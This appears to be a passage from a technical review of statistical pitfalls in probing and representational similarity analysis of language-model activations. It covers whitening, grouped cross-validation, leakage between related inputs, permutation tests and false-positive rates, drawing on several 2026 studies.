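The table lists the assumptions behind the tests developed for brain recordings and compares them for a typical fMRI study and a study of one network layer that uses different inputs as repeats.

| | Brain recordings | Network layer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of error | measurement noise and changes in brain activity | choice of inputs |
| Independent partitions | separate scanner runs | groups of inputs that share no template, name or source text |
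| Correlation among trials | slow drift and overlapping responses within a run | shared wording and content |
| Covariance estimate | what remains after modelling the response to each stimulus | scatter of inputs around their concept's mean |
| Equal class covariances | often a reasonable approximation | no general reason to expect it |
| Subjects or models | often 10 to 20 people | usually one network |

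Single-trial estimates from the same scanner run can be correlated, so *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) usually recommends averaging them within the run before the analysis. A network study has no runs, so the researcher has to create the partitions. A prompt template might serve as the equivalent of a run, in which case the researcher would first average the prompts from each template.

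Equal covariances are doubtful even in brains. Duong and colleagues found that the size and direction of the noise in mouse visual cortex varied from picture to picture. In networks, one class of inputs can be more varied than another. For example, each city has one correct country but nearly 200 incorrect ones, so false statements about which country a city is in may scatter more widely than true ones.

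Despite these differences, if the two halves contain independently drawn inputs, the cross-validated distance still averages zero for two concepts with the same mean pattern, which is its most important guarantee. The mean pattern is now an average over all the inputs the researcher might have drawn, rather than over repeated measurements. The proof doesn't require normal distributions, equal covariances or equal numbers of inputs. A permutation test also remains valid if it shuffles exchangeable units, such as whole templates, though its null hypothesis is still that the two classes have the same distribution.

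Other guarantees are weaker. When the class covariances differ, a Mahalanobis distance no longer determines the best classifier's accuracy. The z-test based on the covariance formula for crossnobis needs a roughly normal distribution, which is doubtful if the layer varies in only a few directions. A t test across people has no counterpart when there is only one network, so the researcher can test whether that network separates the concepts, but not whether similar networks would.

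Some claims about networks need no statistical test. If a claim concerns only the seven days of the week in one fixed prompt, the researcher can record all seven patterns and calculate their distances exactly, because a network's activations contain no measurement noise. Schütt and colleagues mention a similar case in brain research, a study of finger movements that included all five fingers and so had no other fingers to generalise to. The brain data in that study still contained measurement noise.

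### When whitening treats meaning as noise

Whitening gives less weight to directions in which repeats vary. In brain recordings, the repeats are measurements of the same stimulus. If they are instead different inputs expressing the same concept, whitening gives less weight to directions that vary with the inputs' meaning.

Suppose a researcher compares sentences about large and small cities. Unit 1 responds to the size of the city. Its mean differs by 2 between the classes, and its variance within each class is 4, because large cities differ in size and so do small ones. Unit 2 responds to the length of the city's name. Its mean differs by only 0.5, but its variance is 0.25. If the units are uncorrelated, their contributions to the squared distance are:

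| | Unit 1 (size) | Unit 2 (name length) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwhitened | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Whitened | 4/4 = 1 | 0.25/0.25 = 1 | 2 |

Unit 1 accounts for 94% of the unwhitened distance but half of the whitened one. Whitening reduces its share because the unit responds to differences in size within each class as well as between classes.

Whitening is appropriate for predicting how accurately a probe will label a new city as large or small, because the probe has to cope with the variation within each class, but it is misleading as a measure of how strongly the layer responds to size.

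The whitened distance also depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. If all the large cities have about five million inhabitants and all the small ones about 50,000, the variance of unit 1 might fall to 0.25. With the same difference in means, the whitened squared distance would rise from 2 to 17, although the network hasn't changed. Two studies of the same layer can therefore get very different crossnobis distances if one used more varied sentences.

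A researcher can instead estimate the covariance from paraphrases, by calculating the scatter among several wordings of each statement and averaging it over the statements. Guggenmos and colleagues similarly calculated the noise separately for each picture. Whitening then gives less weight to variation in wording but keeps the variation in city size. The resulting distance no longer predicts how well a probe will classify new cities, so it is a different measure rather than an improved one.

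### How many trials and dimensions there really are

A hundred prompts may contain much less information than a hundred independent ones. Suppose a researcher writes ten templates for a concept and makes ten prompts from each. Suppose also that the activations of two prompts from the same template correlate at 0.5, meaning that half of each unit's variance comes from the template. If a unit has variance σ², the average of m prompts from one template has variance

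σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m,

where ρ is the correlation. For m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.55σ². Averaging over ten independent templates reduces it to 0.055σ², the same variance as an average of 1/0.055 ≈ 18 independent prompts.

Adding prompts to the same templates hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 20 no matter how many prompts each template has. Using 20 templates with five prompts each would raise it to 33, and 100 templates with one prompt each would give the full 100.

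The error in a comparison of two concepts depends on how the templates are divided between them. Suppose ten templates supply 50 true and 50 false prompts. If five templates contain only true statements and the other five only false ones, the difference between the class means has an error variance of 0.22σ² in each unit. If every template supplies five statements of each kind and affects both kinds equally, its effect cancels and the variance is only 0.02σ², less than the 0.04σ² that 100 independent prompts would give. However, the difference between true and false may vary from template to template, and this variation doesn't cancel. A claim about new templates should therefore still treat the template as the sampling unit.

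Shared templates also bias cross-validated distances. Suppose each class has its own ten templates, with ten prompts from each, and the layer has 4,096 units with a variance of 1, half of it from templates. If the classes have the same true mean, the plain squared distance between the sample means averages 2 × 0.055 × 4,096 ≈ 451. If five prompts from every template go into each half of the data, both halves contain the same template effects, which add 2 × 0.05 × 4,096 ≈ 410 to the cross-validated distance. Cross-validation then removes only 9% of the bias. Keeping all of a template's prompts in the same half removes all of it. Probes need the same split to prevent leakage.

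The number of dimensions can also be misleading. When there is no effect, the spread of an unwhitened cross-validated distance is proportional to √tr(ΣΣ). With 4,096 independent units of variance 1, √tr(ΣΣ) = √4,096 = 64. If the same total variance is split equally among only ten directions, each has a variance of 409.6, and √tr(ΣΣ) = √(10 × 409.6²) ≈ 1,295. The null spread is then √(4,096/10) ≈ 20 times as large.

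With 75 independent inputs per class in each of two halves, the standard deviation of the squared distance would be 1.7 for independent units and 35 for ten effective dimensions. A squared distance of 10 would therefore be almost six standard deviations in the first case but less than a third of one in the second.

For unequal variances, the effective number of dimensions is

tr(Σ)²/tr(ΣΣ).

A single high-variance unit can drastically reduce a layer's effective number of dimensions. If 4,095 independent units have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 10,000, the layer has about two effective dimensions. Some units in language models have extreme activations, so *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* clips activations at their 5th and 95th percentiles. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation also helps with single outliers, but not when many units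 rise and fall together.

The effects of the two problems multiply. If the prompts in each half come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the null spread grows by another factor of 5.5. Combined with the factor of 20, this makes the spread about 111 times the value calculated by assuming independent prompts and units. With ten effective dimensions, the null distribution also has a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, as it did with 30 channels in the simulation by Diedrichsen and colleagues.

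A researcher can avoid estimating either number by using a permutation test. If each of ten templates supplies both true and false statements, the researcher can treat each template as a separate part of the data, swap the true and false labels of whole templates, and recalculate the distance after each swap. Ten templates allow 512 distinct swaps, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/512, or about 0.2%, which is small enough for most purposes. With only five templates it would be 1/16, as in Allefeld and colleagues' picture study.

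### Generalising to new inputs and new networks

A claim about how a type of network treats a concept has to account for variation across both training runs and inputs, since each is a sample. Schütt and colleagues worked out how to do this for brain studies, where the samples are people and stimuli. They wanted to test which of several models best predicts a brain region's RDMs and to reach conclusions that hold for new people and stimuli.

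A two-factor bootstrap imitates a repeated experiment by drawing from the existing data with replacement. In each round, the researcher draws a new list of people and a new list of stimuli, rebuilds the RDMs and scores the models again. The variance of the scores across rounds estimates how much they would vary across real experiments. When a stimulus appears more than once in a list, the method leaves out the distance between its copies. That distance is zero in the data and in every model, so including it would make all the models look better.

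The true variance of a score is approximately

σ²_people + σ²_stimuli + σ²_noise,

where the last term includes measurement noise and any effect specific to one person's response to one stimulus. Drawing only new people gives σ²_people + σ²_noise, because each person's data include noise. Drawing only new stimuli gives σ²_stimuli + σ²_noise for the same reason. Drawing both counts the noise once through the people, once through the stimuli and once through their combinations, so the naive estimate is

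σ²_people + σ²_stimuli + 3σ²_noise.

To correct it, Schütt and colleagues run all three bootstraps and calculate

2(σ̂²_people + σ̂²_stimuli) − σ̂²_both.

For example, suppose people and stimuli each contribute a variance of 1 and noise contributes 4, so the true variance is 6. Bootstrapping people gives a variance of 5, bootstrapping stimuli also gives 5, and bootstrapping both gives 14. The correction then gives 2 × (5 + 5) − 14 = 6. Without it, the standard error would be √(14/6) ≈ 1.5 times its true value.

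The exact formula for N people and K stimuli also allows for the fact that a bootstrap underestimates variance in small samples:

[N/(N − 1)] σ̂²_people + [K/(K − 1)] σ̂²_stimuli − [NK/((N − 1)(K − 1))] (σ̂²_both − σ̂²_people − σ̂²_stimuli).

This subtracts one noisy estimate from another, so the result could be far too small or even negative. Schütt and colleagues therefore don't let it fall below either of the one-factor estimates or rise above the naive one.

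Ignoring one of the two samples is much worse than counting the noise three times. In one simulation, two models predicted the RDM equally well over 1,000 stimuli, but each experiment used only a small sample of them. Tests that allowed only for differences between people gave more false positives as the number of people grew, reaching 60% with 40 people, because adding people made the estimate more precise only for the sampled stimuli, on which one model happened to do better. The naive two-factor bootstrap kept false positives below 5% but was extremely conservative. The corrected version was also valid, and in other simulations it estimated the variance accurately with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli.

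The same error is possible with networks. A researcher who tests 40 training runs on the same 20 prompts may mistake a very precise answer about those prompts for an answer about the concept. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap avoids this by resampling both the training runs and the test examples. Schütt and colleagues note that the triple counting affects any experiment with two such factors, so the Multi-Bootstrap's intervals should be somewhat too wide. The excess is small with many runs and examples, because the variance specific to each pairing of a run with an example is divided by the number of runs times the number of examples.

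In their main simulations, Schütt and colleagues used a deep network as a stand-in for the brain. They took activations from one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and turned them into artificial fMRI data. Each simulated voxel averaged nearby units with random weights. They then added measurement noise and the slow response of blood flow, and gave every simulated person a new set of voxels. The analysis had to identify the layer that produced the data. With the corrected bootstrap, a wrong layer significantly outperformed the right one in only 0.3% of the simulations.

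These simulations validate conclusions about brains, because much of the error came from the simulated voxels and scanner. They don't show how the tests perform when a researcher reads every unit exactly and only the inputs vary. No published study seems to have measured the false-positive rate or power of crossnobis or the EDI in that situation.

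## When related inputs fall on both sides of the split

Ordinary cross-validation assigns trials to folds at random. If the data include ten answers to one question, or a true and a false version of one sentence, some of these related inputs end up in the training data and others in the test data. The probe's score then partly reflects its performance on inputs that closely resemble its training data. Several language-model studies from 2026 report scores with and without this leakage, which can raise or lower a score.

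### A probe that was right a quarter of the time

In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained logistic-regression probes to detect whether a passage conflicts with what a model has memorised. The examples came from NQ-Swap, a set of questions that each come with a passage containing the answer. Each example also has a version in which the passage names a wrong answer of the same type, to create the conflict. The probes used 852 activation patterns from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recorded at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4% with a random split and 56% when Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split.

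A small example shows how splitting pairs can do this. It has four pairs of statements, each a true and a false version of one sentence, and a layer with five units. Units 1 to 4 respond to the subject matter. Unit 1 outputs 1 for both statements in pair 1 and 0 for the rest, unit 2 does the same for pair 2, and so on. Unit 5 responds to truth, with the value *s* for true statements and −*s* for false ones. At first *s* is 0, so the layer has no information about truth.

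Suppose the training data contain the false versions from pairs 1 and 2 and the true versions from pairs 3 and 4. The mean true pattern is (0, 0, ½, ½, 0) and the mean false pattern is (½, ½, 0, 0, 0), so a difference-of-means probe has the weights (−½, −½, ½, ½, 0) and a threshold of 0. The true version from pair 1 is in the test data and scores −½, so the probe classifies it as false. The probe also misclassifies the other three test statements, and swapping the folds produces four more errors. Each error occurs because the only training statement about the same subject had the opposite label. Leave-one-out accuracy can fall below chance for a similar reason.

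If both versions of a sentence stay in the same fold, the two training means are equal, so every weight is zero and the probe performs at chance.

Now let *s* be 0.4. Unit 5 gets a weight of 0.8 and adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the score of a true test statement. With the pairs split, this is too little to overcome the −0.5 from the subject matter, so accuracy is still 0%, compared with 100% when the pairs are kept together. If *s* is 0.6, unit 5 adds 0.72, and the probe is right under both splits.

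Near-copies with the same label have the opposite effect. In this example, four short documents replace the four pairs, and each supplies two almost identical sentences. The sentences in documents 1 and 2 are true, those in documents 3 and 4 are false, and *s* is 0 again. If the training data includes one sentence from each document, the weights are (½, ½, −½, −½, 0), and the probe classifies the other four sentences correctly. If the training data excludes documents 2 and 4 entirely, units 2 and 4 get no weight, and the probe classifies their sentences at chance.

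| Labels of the near-copies | *s* | Accuracy with copies split | Accuracy with copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| opposite | 0 | 0% | 50% (guessing) |
| opposite | 0.4 | 0% | 100% |
| opposite | 0.6 | 100% | 100% |
| same | 0 | 100% | 50% (guessing) |

A random split keeps some pairs together on one side, so real scores are less extreme. Yen's 24.4% looks wrong, but a leak that lowers accuracy from 60% to 50% is harder to notice because the layer then appears to have no information. Yen therefore advises against using accuracy from a leaky split to choose a layer. Doing so would favour layers whose signal is strong enough to overcome the leak and could miss layers with a weaker signal.

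### Duplicates, repeated answers and neighbouring tokens

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* compares versions of five language models fine-tuned on correct answers with versions fine-tuned on incorrect ones. As a control, the author trained two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty and fitted a probe to tell their activations apart. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC suspiciously close to 1.0. The patterns included duplicates with the same label. Each pattern was an average over tokens, and short or formulaic responses can produce averages that are identical to the last bit. When such duplicates fall in different folds, a probe can score well by matching them. The author compared the patterns bit by bit, traced the duplicates to their folds, and kept each cluster of duplicates in a single fold.

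This removed the leak, but the AUC remained between 0.99 and 1.00 from layer 1 onwards in all five models. The control carried more information than its design suggested. Two separately trained networks have different weights, so they respond a little differently to every input, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The main comparison has the same problem, because all the honest patterns come from one network and all the dishonest ones from another. No grouping of inputs can separate the effect of honesty from the effect of being a different network. Separating them would require several networks of each kind, with whole networks held out.

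Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, measured leakage between answers to the same question. They generated ten answers to each question with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained detectors to recognise wrong answers from the models' activations. If 75% of the answers go into the training data at random, the chance that a question appears on both sides is

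1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

Splitting by answer gave a higher AUC than splitting by question in all 16 comparisons, which covered two detectors, both models and four sets of questions. The difference ranged from 0.024 to 0.133. The largest, from 0.677 to 0.810, was for an existing detector called HARP, whose published code splits by answer. The training and test sets are almost the same size under both splits, so readers can't tell from a paper's results which split it used. The increase probably occurs because some questions are harder than others. If a model gets most of its answers to a question wrong, a detector that recognises the question can predict that the other answers to it are wrong too.

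Leakage can also occur between the tokens of a single text. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by artificial random processes that move between hidden states. They used a linear probe to estimate the probability of each state, given the letters so far, from the activations at each token. They trained the probe on a random fifth of the last 5,000 tokens and tested it on the rest. With such a split, about 89% of test tokens have a training token within five positions, and neighbouring tokens often have similar state probabilities.

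Balcells and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two other splits. In one, they trained the probe on a continuous block of tokens and tested it on the tokens that followed. In the other, they tested it on a different sequence. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² (the share of variance the probe explains) was 0.986 with the random split, 0.970 with the continuous block and 0.976 with different sequences, so leakage contributed little for most processes. The exception was a family called Arch. In Qwen3.5-9B, the three values were 0.94, 0.92 and 0.92 for a version of Arch that changes state fairly often, but 0.88, 0.64 and 0.74 for the slowest version.

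The processes' definitions help explain the difference. In the faster version, most of the current state's influence on later states is gone within about 7 tokens, compared with about 75 in the slower one. For estimating how often the slow process is in each state, a block of 1,000 tokens is only about as informative as seven independent tokens. The block may therefore be a poor training set as well as a cleaner test. Balcells and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but didn't check it. Slowness can't be the whole explanation, because two other families included equally slow processes, and their results hardly changed.

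### When grouping makes little difference

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, also found that keeping related inputs on the same side of the split had almost no effect. Their probes had to detect a wrong intermediate result in a multi-step arithmetic problem. The dataset contains 1,400 worked solutions to 500 base problems, with one correct solution to each problem and one to three containing an error. They tested four models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. The AUCs were between 0.991 and 0.997 with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, and between 0.992 and 0.998 with whole base problems held out. The two AUCs for each model setup differed by at most 0.003.

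One reason is probably that the signal is strong, as in the example with *s* = 0.6. When a probe is nearly perfect on new problems, leaked information can't raise its score much, and relatives with the opposite label may have too little effect to lower it. Here, every relative of a clean solution contains an error, so leakage should tend to lower the ordinary AUC. The grouped AUC was indeed slightly higher in four of the five comparisons, but the differences are no larger than the usual variation between folds.

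How much related inputs inflate the score also depends on the classifier. Roth put copies of test rows into the training data of tabular datasets and compared six algorithms. With 10% duplication, the average gain in AUC was 0.37 standard deviations for naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, and 1.11 for decision trees, which can memorise single rows. Logistic regression had the second-smallest gain, but this doesn't show that logistic-regression probes on networks are safe. Half of Roth's datasets had 18 or fewer columns, and a probe on thousands of units can fit individual trials almost as easily as a decision tree can.

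Agreement between the two kinds of cross-validation shows only that the chosen grouping made no difference. Goel and colleagues generated all 500 problems from 12 templates, and problems from the same template could still fall on both sides of the grouped split. Their results therefore support a claim about new problems from those templates. In a separate test, they left one of the five error types out of training, and the AUC on the omitted type stayed above 0.91 for every model. Grouping also can't remove a cue that differs between the classes in every pair. The clean and corrupted versions contain different numbers, and they note that digits, units, size and length may all be related to the label.

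In the study of fine-tuning on incorrect answers, keeping each question in one fold lowered the AUC by at most 0.019. The same study's near-chance scores on reworded questions are therefore hard to explain by wording alone, because a new question usually shares less wording with the training questions than a paraphrase does. The author had lost the original computing environment, and the models in the paraphrase test may have been trained with different settings. The probe may have failed on them because it was fitted on a different set of networks.

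### How to choose the group

Baygin and colleagues recommend first deciding what will be new when the model is used, and then holding out whole units of that kind. For a claim about new people, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent units. Repeating cross-validation with different random folds doesn't fix a split made by segment, because each person's data are still on both sides.

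For language models, the unit to group by depends on how the researcher built the data. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) had one set of 1,077 questions about 335 people for Llama-3.1-8B, so they kept all the questions about a person in the same fold. They grouped reading questions by passage and arithmetic solutions by source problem. Each item in a set of trivia questions had its own source, so they used ordinary folds there.

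Translations can also be near-copies. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses Chinese and English versions of the same scenarios and trains a separate probe for each language, so no probe is trained on translations of its test scenarios. For its invented scenarios, it holds out one of eight types at a time, which tests whether a probe works on a new kind of event. It uses random folds for its real cases, so those scores don't show whether a probe would work on a new kind of case.

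Groups are often nested. For example, a matched pair may belong to a base problem, which belongs to a template. Holding out whole templates then keeps the pairs and problems together. Crossed groups are harder to separate. If ten templates are each filled with the same ten cities, giving 100 sentences, holding out two templates still leaves every city in the training data. To test new templates and new cities together, a researcher could hold out two of each, train on the 64 sentences that contain none of them, and test on the four that combine a held-out template with a held-out city. The researcher would have to leave out the other 32.

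The folds used to choose settings also have to keep each group together. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) groups activations by task and chooses the strength of the probe's regularisation with a second round of grouped folds inside each training set. GroupKFold, a common tool for making grouped folds, assigns groups by size rather than at random, so shuffling the rows may not change the folds. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), ten shuffles all produced the same folds, so repeating the cross-validation would have added no information.

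The equivalent precaution in fMRI is to keep scanner runs apart, but it supports a different claim. The same pictures usually appear in every run, so the classifier is tested on new measurements of pictures it was trained on. Repeating an input to a network would only duplicate its activations, so the held-out group has to contain new inputs. Tokens in one text resemble trials in one scanner run more than separate prompts do, because the activations at later tokens depend on earlier tokens.

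### Shuffling labels without breaking up the groups

A permutation test must also keep the groups intact. The right way to shuffle depends on how the labels are arranged within them.

| Labels within a group | Example | What to shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| one of each | a true and a false version of one sentence | swap the two labels in randomly chosen pairs |
| all the same | sentences from a document that is entirely true or entirely false | reassign the labels of whole documents |
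| mixed | ten answers to one question, some of them right | shuffle the labels among the answers to each question |

Shuffling all the labels freely can produce far too many false positives. Suppose a researcher tests a finished probe on ten new documents, five true and five false, each with ten nearly identical sentences. Even a probe that has learned nothing gives all ten sentences in a document the same label, so it gets each document entirely right or entirely wrong. It gets at least six of the ten documents right 38% of the time. But free shuffling treats the 100 sentences as independent, which makes 60 correct answers significant at the 5% level. Shuffling the labels of whole documents instead raises the threshold to nine correct documents.

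With matched pairs, free shuffling has the opposite problem: it causes the test to miss real effects. The two statements in a pair share their subject matter, which cancels when the researcher compares the class means. Free shuffling gives some pairs two identical labels, so the subject matter no longer cancels. If subject matter accounts for half of each unit's variance, the shuffled differences between the means have about twice the variance they should. Swapping labels within pairs avoids this, but it needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level, because five pairs, like the five runs in Allefeld and colleagues' picture study, allow too few distinct swaps.

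Shuffling labels only among answers to the same question tests whether a probe can distinguish that question's right answers from its wrong ones. Sharma and colleagues report a score for the same ability, the within-question AUC, which compares only answers to the same question. A detector that detects hard questions but gives all ten answers to a question the same score has a within-question AUC of 0.5, however high its ordinary AUC is.

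Shuffled labels can also reveal leakage, but only if the shuffling keeps the groups intact. Free shuffling can't rule out a leak, because it gives near-copies unrelated labels. Matching them then no longer helps the probe, which scores about 50% whether the split leaks or not. Many papers report that their probe falls to chance when they shuffle the labels, and in the study of fine-tuned dishonesty the AUC fell to between 0.495 and 0.500. In the example with four documents, a researcher who reassigns the labels of whole documents but still splits the copies between training and test will get 100% every time, although the labels are now random. Swapping labels within the four matched pairs likewise gives 0% when *s* is 0. An average far from 50% after such a shuffle means the split needs fixing.

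## False alarms and missed effects measured on language models

Keeping related inputs in the same fold prevents leakage, but the folds' scores are still correlated because the folds share training data. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) measured how many false alarms this correlation causes by running a complete probing study on data with no effect. They also calculated how easily such a study can miss a real effect.

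Hai and Li looked for the concepts of gender, race, religion and age in six open-weight models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each concept had two groups, such as young and elderly. They wrote 340 template cells, each a sentence with a gap for the person, such as "The ___ works as a carpenter." They combined each of 44 professions with five sentence frames, and each of 20 character traits and 20 activities with three. Filling the gap with "man" and then "woman" gives a matched pair, so each concept had 680 sentences that named a group. Another 680 sentences were neutral, with "person" or "individual" in the gap.

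For each sentence, they averaged a middle layer's activations over all tokens. They fitted a logistic-regression probe with five-fold cross-validation, keeping all sentences from a cell in the same fold, and pooled the held-out scores into one AUC. They repeated this with five random assignments of cells to folds and averaged the five AUCs.

Some data sets contained only matched pairs. In others, a share α of the sentences named a group, and the rest were neutral sentences with random labels.

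### Three thresholds for the same AUC

For the null test, Hai and Li replaced the activations with random noise unrelated to the labels, so every significant result was a false alarm. They kept the cells, folds, seeds and probe the same. They varied the number of units (64 or 768), the number of sentences (100 to 1,000) and α, and ran most settings 1,000 times.

To judge an AUC, a researcher needs to know how much it varies when there is no effect. If the probe is finished and the test set is separate, the standard deviation has an exact formula:

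σ₀ = √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12 n₁n₂)],

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of test sentences in the two classes. For 150 of each, σ₀ is 0.033, and a one-sided test at the 5% level needs an AUC of at least 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.033 = 0.555. Hai and Li compared this threshold with a lower and a higher one.

| Assumed standard deviation | Threshold with 300 sentences | False positives at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
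| σ₀/√5 (seeds treated as independent) | 0.525 | 22–32% |
| σ₀ | 0.555 | 7–11% |
| 1.4σ₀ | 0.577 | 2–4% |

The five seeds divide the same sentences in five ways, so dividing the standard deviation by √5, which would be correct for five new samples, makes it too small. For a difference-of-means probe on many units of noise, the AUCs from two seeds correlate at about 0.8. Averaging five of them therefore reduces the standard deviation by about 9%, not the 55% that dividing by √5 assumes.

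The textbook σ₀ is still too small because the folds are dependent. For accuracy, this dependence multiplied the variance by 1 + 2/π. The same argument for AUC gives 1 + 3/π, or 1.95, so the standard deviation is 1.40 times σ₀ for one seed and about 1.28 times for the average of five. Hai and Li used logistic regression, so these factors apply only roughly, but they measured 1.26 and 1.31 with 768 units and 1.17 to 1.27 with 64 units.

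That one factor accounts for all three false-positive rates. If the true standard deviation is 1.31σ₀, noise should exceed the three thresholds 29%, 10% and 4% of the time. In the setting where the measured factor was 1.31, the observed rates were 28%, 10% and 4%.

The table leaves out a deliberately flawed setting, in which Hai and Li drew 1,000 sentences from the 680 that named a group, so many sentences appeared more than once. The three false-positive rates rose to 37%, 22% and 12%, so even the widest threshold failed. (Their summary gives 22–37% for the first method because it includes this setting.) Duplicates raise the sentence count without adding information. If the sentences were random draws with replacement, the duplicates alone would widen the spread by a factor of √(1 + 999/680) = 1.57. Multiplying this by the usual factor of about 1.22 gives the 1.92 that Hai and Li measured.

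False alarms also accumulate over many tests. With σ₀ as the standard deviation, the chance of at least one false alarm in 24 tests (six models times four concepts) was between 83% and 95%. Using 1.4σ₀ and dividing the significance level by 24 reduced that chance to 3% or less. On the real activations, Hai and Li ran 216 tests at nine values of α. Replacing σ₀ with 1.4σ₀ removed 14 of 176 detections, all 14 in data sets where at most a tenth of the sentences named a group.

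The multiplier of 1.4 is the largest measured factor, 1.31, plus a safety margin. It suits this probe with five folds and five seeds, and another protocol would need its own null test. Qwen's layers are also several times wider than any that Hai and Li simulated, and simple noise may not behave like real activations, whose units are correlated.

In one check that used real activations, Hai and Li gave the neutral sentences random labels and tried to predict the labels with three kinds of classifier. None of the 72 tests was significant. A false-positive rate of 22% would almost certainly have produced at least one significant result, but a rate of 3% would produce none in 72 independent tests about 11% of the time, so the check can't establish the exact rate.

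### Shuffled labels and random directions

A permutation test needs no multiplier, because each shuffle reproduces the dependence between folds. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a permutation test for a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 prompts. It repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of regularisation, 200 times per layer with shuffled labels.

Refitting the probe for every shuffle can be slow, but Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, describes a shortcut for ridge regression, a linear probe whose scores are themselves weighted sums of the training labels. The held-out scores are

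û = Πy,

where y lists the labels and Π depends only on the activations, the folds and a fixed regularisation strength. The researcher computes Π once, and each shuffle then takes a single multiplication. With 1,000 items in each class and 2,048 units, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds after 6.5 seconds of preparation. Braun estimates that refitting every probe would have taken 1.9 hours.

Braun tested whether a model had memorised a benchmark's questions by checking whether a probe could tell them from similar questions the model had not seen. In simulations with no effect, a test that resampled the questions but kept the fitted probe gave 3–9% false positives at the 5% level. A permutation test that refitted the probe gave 2–2.5%. The difference is in the same direction as Hai and Li's result, since the first test does not account for the uncertainty in fitting the probe. But most settings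 had only 40 to 60 simulated data sets, so each rate could be wrong by several percentage points.

Braun found a much larger problem when comparing the probe with a control classifier meant to capture surface differences between the two sets of questions. Increasing the control's features from 96 to 1,200 lowered its accuracy from 65% to 57%, because it had more weights to estimate from the same data. The weaker control increased the probe's advantage and raised the false-positive rate from 3% to 99%, even though the activations contained no effect.

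Subtracting a baseline adds uncertainty to a test, even when the baseline is sound. In one test on a real model, Braun subtracted a baseline estimated from a random split of the comparison questions and got p = 0.0075. But across eight splits, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the permutation null. Adding the two variances makes the null distribution √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times as wide. With this wider null, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and Braun withdrew the detection.

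*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fits null probes on shuffled labels and uses a t test to compare their accuracies with those of the real probes over repeated runs. When the probe has to transfer to a different grammatical rule, each run draws new training sentences but reuses the same test sentences. These runs are more like Hai and Li's seeds than new experiments, so with enough of them, a small accident of the test set could produce a significant result. The paper also requires the real probes' mean accuracy to be at least 5% above the null, which gives some protection.

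Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe's scores are related to the labels, but it can't show that the probe has found the intended concept, because two classes often differ in many directions at once. Yen had this problem with the probe for conflicts between a passage and what the model had memorised. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to break biographies with an altered year into single claims. It restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. At the last layer, the probe separated these two kinds of claim with an AUC of 0.98.

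If the scores were unrelated to the labels, σ₀ would be 0.046 and 95% of AUCs would lie between 0.41 and 0.59. Random directions in the same layer gave a 95% range of 0.09 to 0.91. An AUC of 0.85 would therefore be overwhelming evidence that the scores are related to the labels, but it would be unremarkable for a random direction. The observed AUC of 0.98 is outside both ranges, but after correction for the 21 layers tested, it was significant for only two of Yen's three ways of drawing random directions. Probes fitted directly on the claims reached at least 0.98 at every layer, so almost any difference between the claims might have helped the original probe.

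All these nulls apply to a probe or direction fixed in advance. If a study searches many candidates and reports the best one, its null must include the same search. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searches 1,024 attention heads in a language model for the one whose distances between demographic groups best match those from a survey. With the survey's group labels shuffled, the best head still reached an average correlation of 0.21 to 0.32.

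### When only some inputs carry the concept

In Hai and Li's study, all 24 combinations of model and concept had an AUC of 1.000 on matched pairs. The same models had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.73 on a set of 300 sentences in which only 30% named a group, so the drop came from the change in sentences.

Hai and Li derive the best possible AUC for such a mixture. They assume that a probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each class, and that neutral sentences lie midway between the two groups. If s is the Mahalanobis distance between the groups, their average scores under the best probe are s/2 and −s/2 standard deviations, and the neutral average is 0.

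The AUC compares one random sentence from each class. Both sentences name a group with probability α², and their average scores then differ by s. Exactly one of them does with probability 2α(1 − α), and the difference is s/2. Otherwise both are neutral, and the comparison is a coin toss. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2, so

AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

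If s is large, both values of Φ are practically 1. For α = 0.3, the AUC is then 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49/2 = 0.755.

The observed values are 0.03 to 0.08 lower than the formula's, mainly because the formula describes the best possible probe. In each fold, the probe was trained on about 240 sentences, only about 72 of which named a group. In simulations where Hai and Li knew and used the best direction, the formula was accurate to within 0.006.

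They also estimated s from the matched pairs and used it to predict the AUC at nine values of α. The typical error was 0.015, and the worst average error for any model and concept was 0.048. This is good evidence for the mixture argument but hardly any for their estimates of s. Once s is above about 6.6, the formula is within 0.005 of

½ + α(2 − α)/2,

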